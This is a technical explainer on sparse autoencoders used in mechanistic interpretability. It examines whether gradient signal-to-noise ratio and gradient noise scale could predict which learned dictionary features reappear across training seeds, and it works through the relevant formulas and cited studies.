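# Can gradient noise predict which learned interpretability features to trust?

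## Dictionary features and three ways to trust them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its hidden units, called latents or features, often have a recognisable meaning. For example, one may respond to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. SAEs are a dictionary-learning method, meaning that they describe each data point as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers often use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs.

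Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often learn different features. Anyone who studies a feature from one run therefore needs a reason to think it reflects the language model rather than an accident of that run. The gradients, which determine how each training example changes the SAE's weights, might provide such a reason. Features whose gradients agree across examples may be the more trustworthy ones.

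### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents a token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A single entry of this vector is called a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from seeing one fire. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

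The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. Activating one direction then slightly activates others, but this interference stays low if each concept is rare, because two concepts seldom occur together. One network in the paper had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. It represented only the two most important when all five were common, and more as they became rare.

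Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition by letting only very few neurons fire at once. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a calculation shows why. Take one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first concept only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that mixes two concepts predicts better, so training favours it. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and search for the directions after training.

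### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. An SAE with m features consists of an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those values:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The number of features m is usually several times n. Bricken and colleagues split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. The reconstruction is x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ, where the decoder column dᵢ is the i-th column of D and gives the direction that feature i adds to the activations when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

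Squared error alone would not identify a useful dictionary, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in many ways. Requiring only a few features to be active narrows the choice, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce this requirement.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds an L1 penalty. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks all of them and makes the reconstruction worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can also fall without making the activations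 any sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty and leaves the output unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each decoder column at length one.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted this design because it fixes the number of active features directly and needs no sparsity penalty. To prevent dead latents, which are units that stop firing, they added an auxiliary loss and started the encoder and decoder with matching weights. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents in their tests died.

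Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, while an L0 penalty penalizes the number of active features, regardless of their size. Moving a threshold by a tiny amount does not change this number, so the ordinary gradient cannot be used to set the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from examples whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide, so the gradient noise of a JumpReLU SAE depends partly on the window width the researcher chose.

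Transcoders have the same kind of sparse hidden layer as sparse autoencoders, but they learn to predict a model layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations.

### Fidelity

A researcher who asks whether to trust a dictionary may first want to know how much of the model's activity it preserves. The simplest measure is explained variance:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

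where x̄ is the average activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. In the main setting of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 reach about 0.89.

A small reconstruction error can still affect information the model needs. For the second measure, the researcher therefore replaces x with x̂ at one layer, runs the later layers as usual, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test suite, scores this as the share of loss recovered, (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero.

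That score makes the SAE look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that almost any replacement is better. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this scale. But with the SAE's reconstruction patched in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

These numbers apply to a whole dictionary. To get a value for one feature, a researcher sets that feature to zero and measures how much the reconstruction or the next-token loss worsens. High fidelity is also weak evidence that features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could perfectly rebuild each activation with one active feature without explaining anything.

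### Stability

A feature has cross-seed stability if a similar one appears when the SAE is trained again from another random start. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers first have to match features between the two runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, which is too loose to show that two features are identical but far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random before matching, and no pair reached the threshold.

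Suppose that two runs each learn three features, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

One method takes the best match for each feature of run A, which gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. All three pass the threshold, and their average, the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), is 0.83. But A2 and A3 both have B2 as their best match. Taking the best match for each feature of run B instead gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and the MMCS falls to 0.72.

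The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, so no feature is matched twice. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 would lower the total to 2.00. The cosine between A3 and B3 is only 0.40, so only two of the three features count as shared.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer the one-to-one method and also require the encoder and decoder directions to lead to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By that rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The simpler best-match rule gives nearly the same share in their data, but the two rules can give very different results elsewhere, so a stability figure means little without its matching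 rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and in one setting 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 while under 2% passed the strict rule.

Both methods compare two dictionaries at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead score each feature across many SAEs. They choose one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its features, compute the share of the other SAEs that have a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that feature. This share is the feature's reappearance probability. They call a feature stable if the probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

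### Interpretability

A feature is interpretable here if a short description captures when it fires. Since a dictionary may hold thousands or millions of features, language models do most of the judging. One model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire in new passages, and the auto-interpretability score measures how good those predictions are. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score, while SAEBench uses the share of passages that the model classifies correctly.

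This score is coarse for a single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues used 15 passages to write each description and 14 to test it, so one wrong answer moves the score by seven percentage points. The score can also reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, a description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well.

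Averages over a dictionary are steadier, though differences between similar SAEs are hard to detect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one fixed SAE five times and found that two single scores must differ by about 0.016, on a mean of 0.84, for the difference to be reliable. Chanin then trained four variants of one design from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 quality measures showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from seed and checkpoint noise, and auto-interpretability was not one of them. A statistic meant to predict which of several similar runs is most interpretable would have very little real difference to predict.

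A good description also doesn't imply that a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received high scores, but few of them reappeared when the SAEs were trained with other seeds.

### What a stability check costs

A researcher can measure fidelity and interpretability on one trained SAE. Measuring stability requires at least one more full training run, and measuring it precisely for each feature requires many. If a feature reappears with probability p and the researcher trains N further SAEs, the standard error of the estimate of p is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 with two further runs and 0.05 with 95.

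Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each on a billion tokens, to estimate precisely how often features reappear. Lim and colleagues trained three seeds in most of their experiments and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other two. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would get that label only about half the time. Both groups worked with small language models. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, and four more seeds would bring the total to 200 billion.

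Most users of an SAE therefore have one dictionary and no direct information about its stability. If the training code could log a number during that one run that predicted which features would return in another, they would not need the extra runs. This is plausible, since Lim and colleagues show that several statistics of a finished SAE predict stability and take little compute, though none involves gradients.

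### What a gradient statistic would have to predict

Whether gradient noise can predict which features to trust depends on which statistic is used, when it is measured, what property it should predict, and whether it describes a single feature or a whole run. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio compares a parameter's average gradient with that gradient's spread across examples. Every parameter has its own ratio, so a researcher can pool the ratios over one feature's weights and compare the result with that feature's reappearance probability, its effect when removed, or its auto-interpretability score. The gradient noise scale is a single number for all the parameters together, so it cannot rank the features within a dictionary. It can instead be compared with properties of a whole run, such as explained variance, MMCS or the share of stable features. Timing matters for both statistics because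 the average gradient is large while features are forming and shrinks towards zero as training converges.

Stability is the most valuable target because the other two properties can already be measured on a single run. It is also an awkward target for gradient noise, which measures variation between training examples. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every seed the same data in the same order, so their results measure sensitivity to the starting weights. A feature could receive very consistent gradients in one run and still exist only because of that run's starting weights.

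The central question is then whether a feature's gradient signal-to-noise ratio, logged at a stated point in one run, predicts its reappearance probability better than simpler measures, such as how often it fires. No published study appears to have tested this directly, so the arguments for and against rely on what gradient statistics have predicted in other networks and on what else is known to make features stable.

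## How gradient noise is measured

At each step of training a neural network, the training code computes the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its entry. The gradient of the loss on a single training example is called a per-example gradient, and it differs from example to example. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) and the gradient noise scale both compare the average of these gradients (the signal) with their spread (the noise).

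### From single examples to batches

Training code usually averages the gradient over a batch of B examples. Let G be the mean of the per-example gradients over the whole data distribution, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are the variances for the individual weights. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) starts from the standard result that the average gradient of a random batch has mean G and covariance Σ/B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore divides the variance by four and halves the typical error.

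This rule is exact only when the examples are independent. In SAE training, each example is the activation vector of one token, and neighbouring tokens tend to have related activations. A batch made of long unbroken passages can therefore give a noisier gradient than Σ/B predicts. Shuffling activations from many texts before forming batches removes most of this extra noise.

### The ratio for one parameter

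For a single parameter, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, define

GSNR = (mean of the per-example gradient)² / (variance of the per-example gradient)

Suppose a weight has gradients of 1, 2, 2 and 3 on four examples. The mean is 2, the variance is 0.5 and the GSNR is 8. Another weight with gradients of −4, 0, 4 and 8 has the same mean, so its average step is the same, but the variance is 20 and the GSNR is only 0.2.

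Measured GSNR values are usually far below 1. When Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers, the share of examples that agreed on the sign of a parameter's gradient rose from about 50% to only about 56%. If the gradients followed a bell curve, 56% agreement would mean a GSNR of roughly 0.02.

Ratios this small are easy to overestimate. The squared average of n noisy gradients exceeds the true squared mean by the variance divided by n, on average, so a naive estimate comes out near GSNR + 1/n. With 100 examples, the estimate for a true value of 0.02 comes out around 0.03, and the estimate for a parameter with no signal comes out around 0.01. Using many more than 1/GSNR examples or subtracting the 1/n bias reduces this error.

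### The noise scale for a whole network

McCandlish and colleagues summarize all the parameters in one number, the simple noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" introduced the ratio tr(Σ)/|G|² to estimate how large a batch is worth using. The trace of Σ, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the gradient entries, and |G|² is the squared length of the average gradient. A fuller version also weights each direction by the curvature of the loss, and the two versions agree if the loss curves equally in every direction.

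The noise scale has a direct meaning. At batch size B the total noise variance is tr(Σ)/B, so

squared signal / noise variance = |G|² / (tr(Σ)/B) = B / noise scale

If the noise scale is 100, the ratio of signal to noise is 1 in a batch of 100 examples, 0.25 in a batch of 25, and 4 in a batch of 400.

For a network with a single parameter, the noise scale is just 1/GSNR. For many parameters, dividing the sum of the squared means by the sum of the variances gives

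1 / noise scale = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where rⱼ is the GSNR of parameter j and wⱼ is its share of the total variance. The noise scale thus reflects an average GSNR in which the parameters with the most variable gradients count most.

### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

Nobody observes G or Σ directly, and the squared length of a batch gradient overstates |G|² because it includes noise:

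expected |G_B|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

This equation has two unknowns, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to solve it. McCandlish and colleagues use the estimators

|G|² ≈ (B_big |G_big|² − B_small |G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

tr(Σ) ≈ (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

Take a network with |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 100. The expected squared gradient length is 1 + 100/1 = 101 for a single example and 1 + 100/64 = 2.5625 for a batch of 64. Putting these values into the estimators gives

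|G|² ≈ (64 × 2.5625 − 101) / 63 = 63/63 = 1

tr(Σ) ≈ (101 − 2.5625) / (1 − 1/64) = 98.4375/0.984375 = 100

and a noise scale of 100. In the batch of 64 the squared signal is 1 and the noise variance 1.5625, so their ratio is 0.64, which is 64/100.

The estimate of |G|² is a small difference between two large numbers, here 164 and 101. If the one example had a squared gradient length of 170, the estimate would be negative. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) got some negative values in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* when they applied this method to language models with batches of 1 and 64. They averaged the two estimates separately over 4,096 batches before taking their ratio. Averaging the ratios instead would let a few near-zero denominators dominate the result.

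When training runs on several processors, measuring gradient noise adds almost no computation, because each processor already computes a small-batch gradient before the code averages them. But using gradients from single examples gives a more precise estimate. In simulations for *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) found that, for a given amount of data, the error was always lowest when the small batch was a single example, and the size of the large batch made no difference.

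### The gradient of one SAE feature

Feature i of an SAE adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂, so the gradient of the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² with respect to its decoder column dᵢ is

gᵢ = −2zᵢ(x − x̂)

The direction of the gradient for a feature's decoder column depends on the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation vector that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not reconstruct. The gradient's size grows with the feature's activation. Each training step moves the column towards the residual on tokens where the feature is active. The gradient is zero on all other tokens, so the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) depends on how often the feature fires.

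A decoder column with its length fixed at one can rotate but cannot grow, so only the part of the gradient at right angles to the column, or tangent to the sphere of unit vectors, matters:

tᵢ = gᵢ − (gᵢ · dᵢ)dᵢ

For example, if the column is (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 2 and the residual is (1, 0), then the gradient is (−4, 0). Subtracting its component along the column, (−1.44, −1.92), leaves a tangent part of (−2.56, 1.92). The optimizer steps in the opposite direction to this tangent part, which turns the column towards the residual.

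Gerasimov and colleagues remove the parallel component in this way during training. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that the code should project the gradient before passing it to the optimizer, then rescale the column to length one after the optimizer's step, because even a tangent step makes the column slightly longer. If the code only rescales, the optimizer's running averages include a component that has no lasting effect on the column.

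A noise scale for the whole dictionary pools all these columns, so it hides differences between features. Suppose a dictionary has two features, each with a squared mean gradient of 1, and their gradient variances are 10 and 190. The noise scale is (10 + 190)/(1 + 1) = 100. It would also be 100 if both variances were 100, even though the features would then be equally noisy instead of differing by a factor of 19. The noise scale may also vary little between runs. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a grid of image-classifier runs with a second random seed and measured almost the same noise scales.

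Ranking features requires a GSNR for each one. A natural definition pools the entries of its column:

GSNRᵢ = |mean of tᵢ|² / (mean of |tᵢ|² − |mean of tᵢ|²)

This is the inverse of a noise scale computed for that column alone. It extends the work of Gray and colleagues, who tracked a separate noise scale for each layer of a language model. Averaging the GSNRs of the column's individual entries would be less satisfactory because the result would depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

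The calculation is cheap. With e = x − x̂, the squared length of the tangent gradient on one token is

|tᵢ|² = 4zᵢ²(‖e‖² − (dᵢ · e)²)

In the example above, this gives 4 × 4 × (1 − 0.36) = 10.24, which matches the squared length of (−2.56, 1.92). The code can compute the squared length from values the SAE already produces, without storing a gradient for every token. It needs to store only a running mean of tᵢ, which takes as much memory as the decoder, and one extra number per feature.

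### A cheaper proxy from Adam

Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimizer that already keeps two running averages for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define them as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where g is the current batch gradient and β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly old values fade. Adam's step is proportional to m/√v. The average m estimates the mean gradient, while v estimates the mean of its square, which is the squared mean plus the variance. The ratio m²/v is therefore close to 1 when successive batches agree and small when they do not, and anyone can read it from the optimizer's memory at no extra cost.

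The optimizer in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses these averages similarly, taking m² as the squared signal and v − m² as the variance. This works best if both averages decay at the same rate, because only then is v − m² guaranteed not to be negative, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*.

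The ratio has a noise floor, because m is an average over a limited number of batches and does not settle at zero even if the true mean is zero. The weight of the gradient from j steps ago is (1 − β₁)β₁ʲ. For independent gradients with mean zero and variance s², the average of m² is s² times the sum of the squared weights:

f = (1 − β₁)² (1 + β₁² + β₁⁴ + …) = (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, f is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, while v averages s². For pure noise, the average of m² is therefore 5.3% of the average of v, as if m were a plain average of 19 batches. A real signal raises this ratio. The table shows the ratio for different signal strengths, measured as batch size times GSNR.

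| B × GSNR | β₁ = 0.9 | β₁ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.910 |

Weak signals almost disappear at β₁ = 0.9. A single reading for one parameter is even less reliable, because under Gaussian noise the standard deviation of m² is 1.4 times its mean. Zhou and colleagues tracked a rescaled version of the ratio while training language models of up to a billion parameters, with equal decay rates. Its distribution stayed close to that of pure noise throughout training. This suggests that m²/v for one weight at one moment carries very little information, though an SAE might behave differently. Pooling over the hundreds of entries in a decoder column gives a much steadier number.

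The expected floor can also be subtracted. If the signal and noise stay constant, then on average m² − fv equals (1 − f) times the squared signal, and v − m² equals (1 − f) times the noise variance. After averaging over a column or many steps, the ratio

(m² − fv) / (v − m²)

estimates B × GSNR. The factor 1 − f plays the same part as Bessel's correction, the familiar use of n − 1 instead of n in a sample variance, as Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, point out. Dividing by B then gives the GSNR per example. Without that division, runs with different batch sizes are not comparable, because Adam sees only batch gradients and their variance shrinks as B grows.

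Both averages start at zero and approach their true values at different speeds, so the code needs Adam's usual start-up correction. Without it, m²/v is about 43 after ten steps with a constant gradient, although its true value is 1. Rare features cause a longer-lasting problem. Suppose a feature is active in one batch out of every hundred, with gradients of equal size and random sign. With the usual settings, m²/v jumps to nearly 1 when the feature is active and falls below 0.01 within about 22 steps, because m fades much faster than v. For rare features, m²/v measured at a single step would therefore mostly reflect how recently each feature was active.

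### Measurement time and learning rate

At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients on individual examples usually still vary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives this for a decoder whose feature activations are known. At the best decoder, the gradient on one example is the leftover noise times the feature activations, and its mean is exactly zero. Every feature then has a GSNR of zero, so measuring GSNR at full convergence could not distinguish good features from bad ones.

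Before that point, the pattern depends on the network. McCandlish and colleagues trained a language model whose noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early on and averaged 150,000 over the run. In a small image autoencoder, it was about 2 both early and on average. Liu and colleagues found that the GSNR of deep image classifiers started low, rose early and stayed high, while in shallow models such as logistic regression it fell throughout. An SAE has only one hidden layer, so either pattern is plausible. Features may also form at different times, so a high GSNR at a given step could mean only that the feature's column is still changing.

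A higher learning rate also lowers the measured noise scale, because larger steps keep the weights further from the minimum, which makes the average gradient longer. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose about 16-fold and then returned to roughly its earlier value. Gray and colleagues repeated the test on a language model and found the predicted response to the learning rate but not to the batch size. Late in training, part of the measured signal is therefore the pull back towards the minimum after earlier noisy steps, and a falling learning rate changes that part even if the features stay the same.

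This matters most when comparing different runs. Aach and colleagues measured the noise scale in 433 runs and found that well-tuned runs with different batch sizes followed similar curves, while poorly tuned runs differed greatly from them. Features within one SAE share a learning rate and a batch size, so comparing them at the same step avoids much of this problem.

### Window length and extra losses

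A longer averaging window lowers the noise floor but responds more slowly. An average with a decay rate of 0.99 is as noisy as a plain average over 199 batches, and one with a rate of 0.999 is as noisy as a plain average over 1,999. Aach and colleagues found that noise-scale curves were jumpy at a rate of 0.9 and over-smoothed at 0.999, and chose values between 0.95 and 0.995. A longer window also gives an SAE feature's column more time to rotate. If it rotates, gradients from different moments partly cancel, and the method counts the feature's movement as noise.

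Freezing the SAE at a checkpoint avoids this. The researcher runs fresh tokens through it and computes tᵢ for each without updating the weights, much as Merrill and colleagues did with saved language models. A million tokens would add 0.1% to the data used in a billion-token training run. But a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would be active only about ten times in that sample, too few for a reliable ratio.

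Extra terms in the loss can create a signal unrelated to the data. For example, Jedryszek and Crook penalize the size of the encoder and decoder weights. For given weights, the penalty's gradient is the same on every example, so it shifts the mean gradient and leaves the variance unchanged. If a parameter has a mean gradient of 0.1 and a variance of 1, its GSNR is 0.01. A penalty that adds 0.3 to every gradient raises the GSNR to 0.16, although the gradients from the data haven't changed.

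Using only the tangent part of the decoder gradient removes some of these terms. A penalty on the squared weights has a gradient that points along the decoder column, so the projection removes it. The projection also removes the gradient of the sparsity penalty in *Aligned Training* (2026), which multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder column instead of fixing that length at one. The gradient of a penalty on the absolute values of the weights generally remains after the projection. So does that of the auxiliary loss that some SAE designs use against dead latents, which can give a unit a gradient even on tokens where its ordinary activation is zero. The safest measurement therefore uses the gradient of the reconstruction error alone.

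## The view that consistent gradients mark real features

Liu and colleagues proposed the GSNR to explain why neural networks generalize to data outside the training set. If most training examples push a parameter in the same direction, the parameter probably encodes a pattern that those examples share, and new examples from the same source should share it too. If the examples push in different directions, the average gradient mostly reflects which examples happened to be in the training set. For an SAE, a high GSNR would then suggest that a feature responds to something real in the activations.

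Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate the mechanism with a linear model that has six inputs and four training examples. Each example has a private input active only on that example, and all four share the sixth input. The shared input's weight gets the same gradient on every example. A private input's weight gets a gradient on only one example, so its GSNR is 1/3. All weights start at zero, and training moves the shared weight to 0.8 and each private weight to 0.2. On a fifth example with a new private input, the model's prediction has the right sign and 80% of the right size. Without the shared input, the model still fits the four training examples perfectly but predicts zero on the fifth.

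### The one-step generalization ratio

Liu and colleagues quantify this idea by measuring how much of the improvement from one training step carries over to new data. Their one-step generalization ratio, R, is the expected drop in loss on a test set divided by the expected drop on the training set. An R of 1 means the step lowers both losses equally on average, and an R of 0 means it lowers only the training loss.

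Take one parameter whose per-example gradient has mean g and variance ρ², and let both sets contain n examples. The average gradients are

training set: g + ε

test set: g + ε′

where ε and ε′ are independent sampling errors. The non-overfitting assumption enters here. It states that the two average gradients follow the same distribution, so both errors have mean zero and variance ρ²/n. This is exactly true at the random start, when the weights do not yet depend on the training set, and becomes less accurate as the network fits that set.

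Gradient descent changes the parameter by −λ(g + ε), where λ is the learning rate. The small-step assumption is that λ is low enough for the loss to change along a straight line. Each loss then drops by the size of the step times its own gradient:

training drop ≈ λ(g + ε)²

test drop ≈ λ(g + ε)(g + ε′)

On average over many random training and test sets, the terms with a single error vanish, and so does the product εε′. Only the square ε² remains, with an average of ρ²/n:

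expected training drop ≈ λ(g² + ρ²/n)

expected test drop ≈ λg²

The extra ρ²/n is the improvement that comes from fitting accidents of the training set. Dividing the test drop by the training drop, and writing r for the GSNR g²/ρ², gives

R = r / (r + 1/n) = 1 − 1/(nr + 1)

With 1,000 examples and a GSNR of 0.001, nr is 1 and R is 0.5, so half of the improvement carries over. With a GSNR of 0.01, nr is 10 and R is about 0.91.

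For a whole network, R is an average of these one-parameter values, weighted by each parameter's share of the expected drop in training loss. If the two parameters above contribute equally, R is about 0.70. Summing over all parameters also gives R = n/(n + noise scale), so the noise scale determines R for the whole network. Aach and colleagues caution that the noise scale provides no direct information about generalization. This is compatible with the formula because R describes one small step, while a generalization gap builds up over many. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove a bound on the gap for entire training runs that shrinks as gradients become more consistent, but they describe it as extremely loose.

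### Evidence from image classifiers

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a small network separately on ten random training sets and compared the measured R with the value predicted from the gradients. They repeated this with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, with up to half of the labels randomly changed, and with networks of eight widths. Early in training, the measured and predicted values were nearly equal. The gap between them grew as the networks began to overfit, but the correlation was still high when training converged after 2,500 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the values matched less closely from the start, though the match was still strong until training began to converge.

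Training on random labels is a closer test of whether a pattern is real. A large network can fit random labels by memorizing every example, and the training loss reached zero with both real and random labels. The GSNR rose early with the real labels but stayed low with the random ones, so it distinguished learning from memorizing when the final training loss could not. The rise in sign agreement from about 50% to about 56% also came from training on real data.

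Chatterjee and Zielinski found a similar contrast in a larger network. They measured coherence, which is the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the mean squared length of the per-example gradients. If r is the GSNR pooled over all parameters, coherence equals r/(1 + r). Multiplying coherence by the sample size gives a rough count of how many examples each one helps, including itself. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this count peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 photographs. When they trained the same network on random pixels, the count mostly stayed below 5.

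Chatterjee and Zielinski also changed how gradients are combined during training. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch. They instead computed gradients on three small batches and took the median for each parameter, which suppresses gradients that appear in only one batch. They then trained on the photographs after replacing half of them with noise. With ordinary training, the model learned the real images and the noise almost equally well. With the median method, it learned the real images but not the noise, and the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 77 to 26 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because suppressing inconsistent gradients prevented the memorization.

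But consistent gradients can also accompany memorization. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on random pixels, their count also reached 40. The later layers had highly consistent gradients, but the first layer's gradients were almost perpendicular across examples, which suggests that the first layer did much of the memorizing.

In a model with two hidden neurons, one neuron receives the shared input from the toy problem, and the other receives only private inputs, so it can only memorize. The gradients of each neuron's output weight agree perfectly across the training examples. Consistent gradients on an output weight therefore do not show that its neuron has learned anything general.

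Noisier gradients can improve generalization. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network trained on data with a weak signal in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. They prove that ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss arbitrarily small and still misclassify at least 24% of new examples. Randomly flipping a small share of the labels at every step makes the gradients noisier, but the network then classifies almost all new examples correctly if the data have enough dimensions. Their theorem concerns the strength of the signal in the data, not the GSNR, but it shows that adding gradient noise can prevent memorization.

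### Later methods built on the GSNR

*Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built the idea into optimizers for very large batches. The method estimates each parameter's GSNR from the gradients that different processors compute on their shares of a batch. It rescales these ratios to average 1 within each layer, limits them to between 0.1 and 1, and multiplies each parameter's step by the result. A parameter whose gradients differ widely between processors therefore takes a step as little as a tenth of its usual size. The method allowed the language model BERT to be trained on batches of up to 128,000 examples without a noticeable loss of accuracy, and it reduced the generalization gap by more than 65% for both BERT and an ImageNet classifier.

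Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, used the same statistic in the opposite way. In domain generalization, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. At each step, their method drops some of the parameters with the highest GSNR, so that the network must also use patterns that are less dominant. The method outperformed standard dropout, which drops parts of the network at random.

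Cho and colleagues' optimizer, GENIE, evens out the parameters' contributions to R so that a few cannot dominate training. On five domain-generalization benchmarks, it averaged 66.9% accuracy, against 63.3% for Adam. Cho and colleagues warn that the dominant gradient direction often comes from spurious features, which hold in the training domains but not in new ones.

Favouring high-GSNR parameters helped in one setting and suppressing them helped in another, probably because the test data differed. Jiang and colleagues mostly tested on data of the same kind as the training data, where any common pattern is useful. In a new domain, a pattern that was common in the training data can mislead. Agreement among examples is therefore better evidence that a pattern is common than that it is meaningful. For dictionaries, this suggests that the GSNR is more likely to predict stability than interpretability,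 because SAEs with different seeds train on the same data, which contains the same common patterns.

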